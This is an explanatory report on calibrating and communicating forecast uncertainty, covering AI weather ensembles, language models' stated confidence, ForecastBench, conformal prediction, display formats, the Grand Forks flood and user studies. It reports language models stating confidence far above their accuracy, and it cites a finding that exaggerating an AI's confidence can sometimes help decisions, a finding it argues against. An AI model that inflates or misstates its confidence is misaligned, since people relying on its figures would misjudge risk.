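*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a system can have zero calibration error by giving every answer the same confidence score, equal to its overall accuracy, even though that score doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

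*Sharpness* is how concentrated a forecast is. Wessel and colleagues follow the usual principle that a forecast should be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. An interval of 0.3 to 6 m could hold the outcome 90% of the time and still be too wide to plan with, so a supplier should report both the average width of its intervals and their coverage. Width is not enough by itself, since the contractor's intervals were narrow partly because they were wrong.

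Brier scores can be compared only between forecasts of the same events. If a pump fails on 2% of days, a forecaster who gives a 0% chance of failure every day scores 0.02, which looks much better than the contractor's 0.157.

### Recalibration and its limits

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match its record. The contractor could simply replace any forecast between 10 and 20% with 28%. A smoother method, which *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) mentions for language models, is temperature scaling. In the yes-or-no case it divides the log-odds of each forecast by a constant T:

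ln(q / (1 − q)) = (1/T) ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the original probability and q the corrected one. The developer chooses T on cases held back from training. With T = 1.5, a forecast of 95% becomes 88% and one of 18% becomes 27%. If T is positive, the method never changes which of two events is more likely, so it can repair calibration but cannot help a model that fails to separate the cases.

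Weather services correct whole distributions. For each location and lead time, Wessel and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The distribution's mean depends on the ensemble's mean and the season, and its variance is γ + δs², where s² is the variance of the ensemble's runs. If the runs are too close together, γ and δ widen the forecast. They fitted the correction to forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2022, where it improved the continuous ranked probability score for temperature three days ahead by 14%.

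These checks need data. Estimating the contractor's 28% to within about five percentage points either way would take about 310 forecasts in the same band. With one morning every three days, and only a quarter of those mornings producing a forecast in that band, the contractor would wait about ten years. Pooling data from several sites is quicker, but someone then has to argue that the model errs in the same way at all of them.

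The shortage is worse for rare events. Van Velthoven and colleagues looked for heat in 2022 that beat the local record for the month by more than two standard deviations of that month's yearly maximum. They found 28 cases on a coarse grid covering all land outside Antarctica, and some of these may belong to the same heatwave. A correction fitted to ordinary days may not work for such extremes. In Wessel and colleagues' study, about 48% more heat records occurred than the uncorrected physics ensemble had predicted. After the correction, only 72% of the predicted number occurred. Wessel and colleagues suspect that the normal distribution gives too much probability to extremes.

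A model's good record may no longer apply once conditions change. When ECMWF tested its old AI ensemble with starting data from a new version of its physics model, the forecasts got worse, so it had to upgrade both on the same day in May 2026. A reliability table for the old version is weak evidence about the new one. Changes in the world can also cause errors. In *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026) found that their model put the sea surface too low, by an amount that grew with lead time. They think this is probably because sea level rose throughout the training period, which pulls the model towards a past average. Replacing a factory's pumps or changing a hospital's discharge policy could invalidate a calibration in the same way, probably with less warning.

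### AI weather models

According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found that three single-run AI weather models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) underestimated how often weather extremes broke records and by how much.

Some of that is inevitable when the forecast is a mean. The mean roll of a fair die is 3.5, which is too low every time the die lands on six. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compared the models by how accurate they could be after recalibration. On that measure, GraphCast beat the high-resolution physics run for every variable, type of record and lead time considered. The method fits the recalibration to the same cases it scores, so a user would probably gain less. Single-run models still seem to hold plenty of information about extremes, but it is a mistake to take their raw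 forecasts at face value on a dangerous day.

The ensembles do much better. Wessel and colleagues tested two Google ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on temperatures over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records that occurred were hotter than every run of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. WeatherNext 2's probabilities of record heat were also close to calibrated, with about 97% of the predicted number of records occurring.

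Those results compare the forecasts with ECMWF's own gridded analysis. The AI ensembles still did better than the physics ensemble when checked against 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the records were hotter than every run of either AI ensemble, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. A thermometer measures one spot, while a grid cell covers many square kilometres, so a user at a particular spot should expect temperatures to exceed every run more often than the gridded results suggest.

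Further beyond the record, a model can score better and still give bad probabilities. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble on two-day-ahead forecasts of the very rare heat described above. All four scored better than the physics ensemble, but two gave the heat only about two-thirds of the probability that its observed frequency warranted, and the other two gave it more than twice the warranted probability. The physics ensemble gave it about eight times the warranted probability. These ratios are uncertain because they come from only 28 cases. At the record itself, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain in score came from occasions when no record was broken, so it raised fewer false alarms but was hardly any better when a record was broken.

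Wind is harder to forecast than heat. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN tended to underestimate their peak winds, while the physics ensemble's estimates were within 10% of the reference on average. The spread of FGN's forecasts also showed calibration errors.

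For waves, the evidence is encouraging but thinner. Hahner and colleagues report that the gain of about a day over ECMWF's physics-based wave model corresponds to roughly 10% lower error. Their single-run model underestimated the strongest winds, as models trained on squared error usually do, but not the highest waves. They attribute the difference to a statistical correction of the winds used to produce the training data, and to wave fields having less fine detail to blur. ECMWF's user guide describes its AI ensemble as slightly *over*-dispersive, meaning its runs are spread a little too far apart, the opposite of the fault in the contractor's table. A supplier might use another model or process ECMWF's output further, so its forecasts still need to be checked against the buoy.

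### Language models

A language model can always give a probability when asked for one. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, a position paper, argues that language models have learned how people express confidence rather than how often people are right when they express it.

The evidence from 2026 mostly shows overconfidence, though the best models do fairly well. Small models are the most overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they were right or wrong.

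ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 larger models and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were impossible to answer without inside knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. With four options, a model that guessed at random and honestly said 25% would score 0.1875 on the Brier score. Five of the 15 did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80 and 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105.

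A Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so these figures don't measure calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had given 82.7% as its confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was 0.103, and since lower is better, this shows that its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. All 15 models have since had successors, but newer models are not reliably better, since Flash-Lite was among the most recent in the test.

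The overconfidence may come more from how models report their confidence than from what they know. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside the models, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components and substantially improved calibration by adjusting them. Buyers of access to a commercial model usually can't adjust its components, so they can only recalibrate the stated figures from outside.

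### ForecastBench

Confidence in an exam answer differs slightly from a probability for a future event. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests the probabilities that models give for events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. As Epoch AI notes, this means the answers cannot be in the training data. Some questions come from prediction markets, and the rest are generated from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

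According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the best AI systems scored 68.8 on a forecasting index by October 2026, and superforecasters scored 68.9. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61.

The index is a rescaled Brier score:

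Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Perfect foresight scores 100 and a constant 50% scores 50. A score of 68.8 does not mean that 68.8% of the forecasts were right. It corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, and very different forecasters could earn it. One might give 68.8% to everything that then happened and 31.2% to everything that did not. Another might claim certainty every time and be wrong on nearly one question in ten. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every event a chance of either 11% or 89% would also score about 68.8, and would see the less likely outcome about one time in nine. (ForecastBench adjusts its scores for difficulty, so these equivalents are approximate.)

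Even the best systems, like the best people, are far from knowing the future. Users also can't tell from the index whether a system's "95%" can be taken literally, because a forecaster who is always certain and one who is perfectly calibrated get the same score. They would need the system's reliability table to check that.

One weakness of the comparison with people is that the human forecasts are old. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute says that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment linking their questions to today's "grows less reliable over time". Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes the same criticism. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the criticism is fair.

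Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by giving professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question on its scoring scale. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from zero. Two quite different methods therefore indicate that the best AI forecasters are now about level with the best people.

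That holds for the kinds of question asked in these tournaments. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists it as an open problem how far the skill carries over to less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Whether a particular pump will fail this month is unusual in another way, because the best evidence is often in the plant's own maintenance records, which a system trained and tested on public events may never have used.

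## Choosing between a single number, a range and a probability

The contractor's check raised the estimated chance of waves above 2.0 m from 18% to about 28%. Someone still has to decide whether to show the supervisor a single number, a range or a probability. Each format helps with some decisions and makes particular mistakes more likely.

| Format | Example | What the reader can decide | How people can misread it |
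|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | "Waves 1.6 m" | Which of several days looks calmest | As certain, or as a maximum |
| Range | "0.7 to 2.8 m, nine times in ten" | How much margin to plan for | As the lowest and highest possible values |
| Probability of crossing a limit | "28% chance of waves above 2.0 m" | Whether to act, for that limit only | As a share of the morning, or as too small to matter |
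| Frequency dots | 50 dots along a scale of wave heights, 14 of them above 2.0 m | Whether to act, for any limit | As 50 measured waves |
| Sample outcomes | Several possible curves of wave height through the morning | When a calm spell might open or close | By picking out one curve as the forecast |
| Words | "High waves are possible" | Very little | As almost any probability |
| Set of answers with guaranteed coverage | "The fault is in the seal or the bearing" | Which possibilities to prepare for | As certain to include the right answer |

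Words are a poor choice when the decision depends on how likely something is. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, people have taken "likely" to mean anything from 50 to 99%. People commonly take "possible" to mean either about 5% or about 55%. A supervisor who hears that high waves are "possible" can't tell that the forecast probability is 28%.

A range leaves readers to guess how the probability is spread inside it. Some assume that values near the middle are more likely, while others treat all values as about equally likely. A supervisor who spread the probability evenly between 0.7 and 2.8 m would put the chance of exceeding 2.0 m at about 39%.

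Sample outcomes preserve the timing, which most other formats hide. In a shipping task that the same review describes, Mulder and colleagues (2019) showed people uncertain ice thickness as many separate lines, a fan, box plots or a numerical probability. Decisions did not differ consistently between formats, but the separate lines made the forecast look more uncertain. Sample outcomes can also be animated, appearing one after another. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) compared such animations with error bars and static lines, and found that the animations help people judge whether there is a trend. A supervisor with a fixed limit would probably prefer counting dots to watching an animation.

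Designers often add the average to these displays. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested intervals, animations, density curves and dots, each with and without the mean. Adding the mean slightly biased people's estimates and decisions, which is consistent with their paying less attention to the uncertainty. The effect was small, so it is probably fine to show 1.6 m beside the range if a planner wants it, though preferably not as the largest text on the screen.

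### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build ranges, or sets of possible answers, that contain the truth at a chosen rate. It works with any model because it needs only past forecasts and outcomes. The contractor could use it to correct the supplier's 90% ranges, since only 71 of 100 contained the actual wave height.

For each of those 100 mornings, the contractor calculates a score,

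s = max(L − y, y − U),

where L and U are the lower and upper ends of the range and y is the observed height. A score of 0.3 m means that the height missed the range by 0.3 m, and a negative score means that it fell inside. The contractor sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈101 × 0.9⌉ = 91,

where n is the number of past cases, α is the acceptable rate of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the 91st score is 0.4 m. Moving both ends outwards by that amount turns tomorrow's range of 1.1 to 2.4 m into 0.7 to 2.8 m.

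The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If tomorrow is interchangeable with the past mornings, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in a ranking of old and new scores together. It therefore has a 91-in-101 chance, or about 90%, of being no larger than the 91st old score, and in that case the new range contains the wave height. This holds even if the model is poor, though the ranges will then be wide.

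The 90% is an average over all mornings, so the ranges could contain the height 97% of the time in calm weather but only 70% in rough weather, when the contractor needs them most. The guarantee also no longer holds if conditions change.

The same method can produce a set of answers. Suppose a diagnostic model gives a 62% probability that a pump's fault is in the seal, 25% the bearing, 10% the motor and 3% the sensor. The score for each past fault is one minus the probability the model gave to the true cause. If the score at the required rank is 0.80, the set includes every cause with a probability of at least 20%, here the seal and the bearing. A mechanic would bring parts for both. When a fault is clearer, the set might contain only one cause. A mechanic could easily take that cause as certain, although about one set in ten misses the true cause.

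Experiments suggest that conformal sets help in some cases. Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found in a randomised trial that people classified items more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 600 people label images with AI help. On easy images, conformal sets did no better than showing the model's top answer, and sometimes did worse. They were more useful for images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small. Participants in both experiments chose between categories, so the results may not apply to ranges of wave heights.

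### Salting roads and catching buses

According to the 2021 review, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) found that people made better decisions and trusted a forecast more when it stated its uncertainty in numbers, and that this offset some of the damage done by forecast errors. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes a set of such experiments in detail.

In the first, students ran a road-maintenance company through 120 simulated winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, while leaving them unsalted cost $6,000 if it froze and nothing otherwise. Salting was therefore cheaper on average when the chance of freezing was above one in six. Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. Others got a recommendation from a computer that applied the one-in-six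 rule. Students who did well could win a few real dollars.

LeClerc measured how much more each player's choices would cost, on average, than the best possible choices. For players who saw only the temperature, the difference was $330 a night. The recommendation reduced this to $293, which was not a significant improvement, while the percentage reduced it to $223 and the frequency to $205. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 2.14 with the temperature alone, 2.58 with the percentage and 2.82 with the frequency.

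LeClerc also doubled the forecast errors for half the nights. Everyone did worse on those nights, but the decline was smaller for players who saw a percentage or frequency. On matched nights when salting was worthwhile, doubling the errors raised their salting rate from 64% to 72%, while the other players' rate fell from 63% to 58%. The forecast temperatures were the same on both sets of nights, so only a probability showed that freezing had become more likely.

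All these figures come from the 150 players who started with the more accurate forecasts. Among the 134 who started with the poor ones, the format made no significant difference to decisions or trust. The bad start may have made them disregard the forecasts altogether. If so, a supplier who launches a weak system can't count on a better display to persuade people to use it.

Players shown a percentage also did worse than those shown only the temperature when the chance of freezing, like the contractor's original 18%, was just high enough to justify salting (17–23%). They left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51%, apparently because they thought the risk was too small. Only two of the 155 players shown a percentage or frequency described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

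In a later experiment, LeClerc gave players both the probability and the recommendation. They made fewer mistakes overall than players given only a temperature, but failed to salt on 51–60% of the nights just above the threshold, about the same as the other group's 55%. Studies of tornado warnings described in the 2021 review similarly found that maps with probabilities prompted more protective action than ordinary warnings when the chance of a tornado was above 50 or 60%, but made little difference at lower probabilities.

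*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) compared a wider range of displays. In the experiment, 408 online workers each decided 40 times when to arrive at a bus stop. They earned coins for time spent on something enjoyable, lost coins for waiting at the stop, and earned less if they missed the bus. One display gave only the predicted arrival time. Others added a probability stated in a sentence, an interval, a curve, or 20 or 50 dots.

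In *When(ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) introduced a display in which dots stand for equally likely bus arrival times. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance. If 18 of them lie at eight minutes or later, someone who reaches the stop in eight minutes has a 90% chance of catching the bus.

People shown the forecast as 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about five percentage points more than people shown only the predicted time. Their choices were also more consistent. People shown a cumulative curve, which gives the chance of still catching the bus at each minute, did nearly as well, although earlier research suggested that the public finds such curves confusing.

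A sentence stating a 60% or 99% chance did nearly as well as 20 dots, but one stating an 85% chance was little better than showing no uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a single probability can't adjust to how much being late matters in each situation. They don't conclude that 60% or 99% is generally better than 85%. One probability is enough for a crane with a fixed limit, but a planner comparing vessels with different limits would benefit more from dots.

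Both experiments tested probability forecasts under more favorable conditions than a barge would offer. The researchers drew the outcomes from the probabilities they displayed, so the forecasts were calibrated by design, unlike the contractor's. Participants also learned the result at once and faced the same choice dozens of times. A supervisor may make only a few heavy lifts a year, and can't learn much from calling one off if the sea then stays calm.

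### The Grand Forks flood

In spring 1997, Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, prepared for the Red River to crest at 49 feet, but it reached 54.35 feet. According to MPR News' *Flood forecasting is a complicated business* (2009), the levees were a little over 51 feet high. The National Weather Service put the damage in and around the two towns at $3.6 billion and attributed no deaths directly to the flood.

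The 49 feet was the higher of two figures in the National Weather Service's late-February outlook. The lower figure assumed no more rain or snow and the higher one assumed a normal amount, so neither allowed for an unusually wet spring. *Service Delivery*, part of the agency's official report on the flood, calls the higher figure roughly a median, because the river had equalled or exceeded the higher figure in six of 12 outlooks since 1980. Many people nevertheless took the two figures as a minimum and a maximum. Some people later took the agency's crest forecasts as certain, and others took them as a level the river would not exceed.

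The official report says that the service's statements generally mentioned uncertainty but that many users "developed a false sense of precision". The agency whose forecast had failed wrote the report, though it also criticises its own conduct. The service kept repeating 49 feet for weeks, even after a blizzard on 5–6 April had changed the situation, and the repetition made the figure seem more certain. The figure was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 record, a flood the city had survived, so it reassured people who might have worried about a larger one. *Caveant admonitus ("Let the forewarned beware")*, a separate review of the disaster, identifies breakdowns at every stage from collecting data to acting on decisions.

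Not everyone treated the forecast as exact. According to the National Weather Service timeline, Army Corps of Engineers crews received an alert on 16 April to raise the levees to 54 feet, while the service was still predicting 50 feet. The service then raised its forecast by half a foot to a foot at a time, reaching 54 feet only on the evening of 18 April. People fighting the flood kept preparing to add "just one more foot" until it was too late to move resources to critical buildings and higher neighbourhoods.

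A probability might have changed the plan earlier. Chicago magazine reports the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate that the river had a 35% chance of topping the levees, based on the Weather Service's record. The service could already calculate probabilities for spring floods and did so that year for the Des Moines basin, but not for the Red River.

Presenting the forecast better would not have made it more accurate. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* describes an analysis that attributes 2.0 feet of a 3.8-foot error in the predicted river level to the way water behaves on the river's very gentle slope, and 0.8 feet to bridges. Forecasters had to extend their table of flows and levels beyond anything previously measured there. A range based on ordinary floods might have been too narrow for this one, but even a rough range would have shown that 51-foot levees left little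 margin.

Forecasts for the river later included ranges and probabilities, but the complaints continued. In 2013 the outlook for Fargo, upstream, gave a crest of 38 to 42 feet, with a 50% chance of topping 40. The river peaked several feet below the level first forecast, and MPR News published *Why was the Fargo flood forecast off by so much?* (2013). One miss isn't enough to tell whether the range was too narrow.

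### Does showing uncertainty cost trust?

Forecasters sometimes worry that a range will look evasive, and precise numbers can be persuasive. Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues (2014) found that people take a precise number as a sign that an adviser is confident.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with an AI system. Sixteen nurses and shift planners tried a prototype that forecasts the demand for care and unplanned staff absences over the next 30 days. With a single forecast line, they rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.00 out of 7. Their confidence fell to 3.94 with a shaded 95% prediction interval added. With a third version that also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out, confidence was 4.44, not significantly different from either of the other versions.

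The shaded band confused participants. When asked which days had the most uncertain forecasts, they often picked the day when the band was highest rather than widest, even though a note explained how to read it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" It isn't obvious what a planner should do with a band, although another participant said high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to schedule extra staff.

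The study found no significant loss of trust, and participants identified the days that needed action almost equally well with and without the shading. Their lower confidence could be appropriate, since the forecasts were uncertain, but they misread the band so often that better understanding probably doesn't explain the change. With only sixteen participants, the study can't rule out a modest effect on trust or performance.

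Larger studies suggest that trust depends on how uncertainty is worded. In seven studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave ranges or numerical probabilities. In five experiments with 5,780 people, Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that stating uncertainty about present facts, such as immigration statistics, reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A supplier therefore risks losing less trust by writing "28%" than by writing "we can't be sure".

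LeClerc found that players trusted forecasts more when they were given probabilities, and argues that probabilities also protect trust when forecasts are wrong. The experiment supports the second claim less well, because doubling the errors reduced trust in every format, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between formats.

Giving a single number can damage a forecaster's credibility long after a serious failure. *Lessons from the flood* (MPR News, 2007) describes the Weather Service as having spent the ten years after the Grand Forks flood rebuilding its credibility. That forecast was badly wrong as well as misleadingly precise, so the single-number format doesn't fully explain the damage.

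### The lift forecast written three ways

When the Weather Service asked people after the 1997 flood what kind of forecast they wanted, some asked for a single best estimate and others for a range or a full set of probabilities. Some wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value. The contractor also has readers with different preferences, on a smaller scale, and can write the forecast differently for each group.

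A single number such as "waves around 1.6 m tomorrow morning" is enough for a crew member deciding whether to pack seasickness tablets, or for a weekly overview of rough and calm days, but it should not be the weather line on the lifting permit.

A range suits a marine planner choosing between vessels, for example "Waves 0.7 to 2.8 m tomorrow morning, central forecast 1.6 m. About one morning in ten falls outside the range." A vessel with a 3.0 m limit has a comfortable margin on most such mornings, while one with a 1.5 m limit would be a poor choice. If the planner regularly compares several limits, a plot of 50 dots would make that easier.

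With one crane and one wave limit, the supervisor needs the probability of exceeding that limit: "There is a 28% chance of waves above 2.0 m tomorrow morning and a 72% chance that they stay within the limit. After 50 similar forecasts, waves exceeded 2.0 m on 14 mornings." Giving both percentages makes it harder to mistake the 28% for the share of the morning with high waves, and the count shows where the figure comes from. The supervisor also needs to know what probability is too high to use the crane, because a 28% risk can look small to someone with a crane waiting.

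## Deciding whether to add confidence scores and explanations

The contractor's supplier offers two additions to the screen that shows the 28% chance of high waves: a label reading "High confidence" and a panel listing the inputs that most influenced the forecast. Either could make the supervisor surer of the forecast but no better at judging it.

A *confidence score* is a number or label that gives an AI system's estimate of how likely one of its outputs is to be correct. It matters most when the system gives a single answer, such as the likely cause of a pump fault, because the reader would otherwise see no uncertainty. Most experiments on scores and explanations use questions with known answers rather than forecasts, such as those of waves or hospital stays. These experiments are good evidence of how people react to scores and explanations, but the effects could be larger or smaller for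 forecasts.

### Labels that match the answer

For *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People first answered each puzzle alone. They then saw an AI's answer, labeled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own. The "AI" was a script that answered ten of the 20 puzzles correctly. That was still better than most people could do alone, since participants in a pilot study got about 26% right.

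The researchers called the confidence calibrated on eight puzzles, where a right answer came with high confidence or a wrong answer with low confidence. They called it miscalibrated on seven, where a right answer came with low confidence or a wrong answer with high confidence. The other five answers had medium confidence. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles but by only 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

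People mostly followed the confidence label. A measure of how readily they gave up a right answer for wrong advice was about three times as high when the advice came with high confidence as when it came with low confidence. People also often kept a wrong answer when the right advice came with low confidence. They rated high-confidence advice as more useful, at 2.48 on a four-point scale compared with 1.87 for low-confidence advice.

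No real system can be calibrated in the sense used here, because a system that could identify its wrong answers would not give them. By the ordinary definition, a calibrated system that is 80% confident is wrong one time in five, and this experiment would count each of those wrong answers as miscalibrated. The 20-point gain therefore comes from labels that always show high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones, and the 2-point gain comes from labels that always do the reverse. The gain from a real confidence score would probably fall between the two.

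The comparison has other weaknesses. Everyone saw both kinds of label mixed together, so nobody used a consistently good or consistently bad system. The puzzles came in a fixed order, and those with misleading labels may have been harder. The share of correct advice in each group also affects the result, because wrong advice can hardly raise anyone's accuracy. People might also respond differently to percentages than to the three labels.

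Fregosi and her co-authors cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, which found that making an AI look more confident than it is can sometimes improve people's decisions, because people read probabilities imperfectly. A contractor who compares a probability with a decision threshold still needs the real probability. If this finding tempted a supplier to exaggerate it, the wrong lifts would go ahead.

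Even a well-calibrated confidence score may not improve decisions. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed recommendations more often when the AI's confidence was high. Their decisions were no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI and had no better way to decide when its confidence was low. A mechanic is in a stronger position, because if the score for "worn seal" is low, the mechanic can open the pump and check.

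### Learning to correct a score

People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they see enough results. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's guess about which colour was most common and its confidence in that guess. People had to judge whether the guess was right, and they found out after each of the 50 trials whether they had judged correctly. The colours were equally common, so only the confidence score could help them.

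One group had an overconfident AI, which was right half the time when it reported about 75% confidence. This group correctly judged 55% of the AI's first ten guesses and 87% of its last ten. Groups with an underconfident or unbiased AI ended with about the same accuracy.

Li and Steyvers model what people learned with the equation

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w ln(c / (1 − c)),

where c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The constant b represents general trust in the AI, and w represents how much the person's trust depends on the score. This is close to temperature scaling, with a constant added. After each trial the person adjusts b and w in proportion to the surprise, g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. At the start, people expected an AI with a stated confidence of 50% to be right about 65% of the time. In the group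 with the overconfident AI, b then fell from 0.62 to −1.9.

A fourth group had an AI that was more often right when its confidence was low. By the end, 44% of this group had not learned to use the score, compared with fewer than 15% of each of the other groups. People can evidently adjust for a score that is too high or too low more easily than for one that falls as the AI's accuracy rises.

These conditions favoured learning because feedback was immediate and the scores separated right guesses from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. Heavy lifts are too rare for people to learn this way, so it makes more sense for the supplier to correct the scores before anyone sees them and to show the record beside them, for example "of 40 past diagnoses with this score, 31 were right". Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which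 an AI's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its advice more than its stated confidence did.

### Hedges and highlighted words

Language models can express confidence in ordinary words, and small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer, even differences few report writers would think hard about, such as "fairly" versus "quite". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's".

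Hedged AI answers can make people more accurate even when the hedges are random. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", regardless of whether they were right. This group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% in a group that saw no hedges, and answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9%. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

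Random hedges can't show people which answers are wrong. People were about as accurate on the unhedged answers (73.6%) as on the hedged ones (75.7%), which suggests that the hedges helped by making people warier of the whole system. That is useful when half the answers are wrong, but with a system that is right 95% of the time, the same wariness could cause more mistakes than it prevents. People with no AI were right 74.2% of the time, so the hedges roughly cancelled out the harm done by this inaccurate system.

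Poelitz and colleagues tested whether hedges help people tell a system's right outputs from its wrong ones. They used recordings of a game in which a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI picks it from a set of 24. The AI had picked the right piece 36% of the time. The experiment's 210 participants took the place of the person giving instructions, read the AI's message and said whether they would accept its move.

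| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges wherever the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

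The hedges on wrong moves worked well, but the researchers could place them only because they knew which moves were wrong. For the more realistic version, they asked the AI for a probability for each piece and added a hedge whenever the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, exceeded 1.34, slightly less than the entropy of a choice between four equally likely pieces. Of the hedged moves, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the hedges were hardly better than random at marking wrong moves.

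Compared with the description alone, these realistic hedges lowered acceptance of right moves by about 18 points and of wrong moves by about 7. Neither change was statistically significant, and there was no sign that people had become better at spotting errors. The absence of a hedge may even have reassured them, since they were slightly more likely than before to accept wrong moves that the AI hadn't hedged.

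The plain description was more useful because people could compare the piece with the one they had asked for, without needing to know how sure the AI was. It cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right moves unchanged. A maintenance system could similarly report "pump 14, drive-end bearing" instead of "bearing fault detected", so that a planner who had asked about pump 41 would notice the mistake.

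*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more detailed displays. Its 192 participants saw eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram of the steps in the argument with a score for each, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

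People who saw the highlighted words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no uncertainty. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Accuracy was 64.8% with the highlighting and 65.7% without it.

One reason may be that the highlighting showed how probable the model found each word while writing, not whether the statement was true. In a sentence such as "The leak comes from the gasket", the word "gasket" could have a low probability because "seal" would have done as well. A false statement can also consist entirely of predictable words, and a reader who sees no red in it may take that as a sign that it is true.

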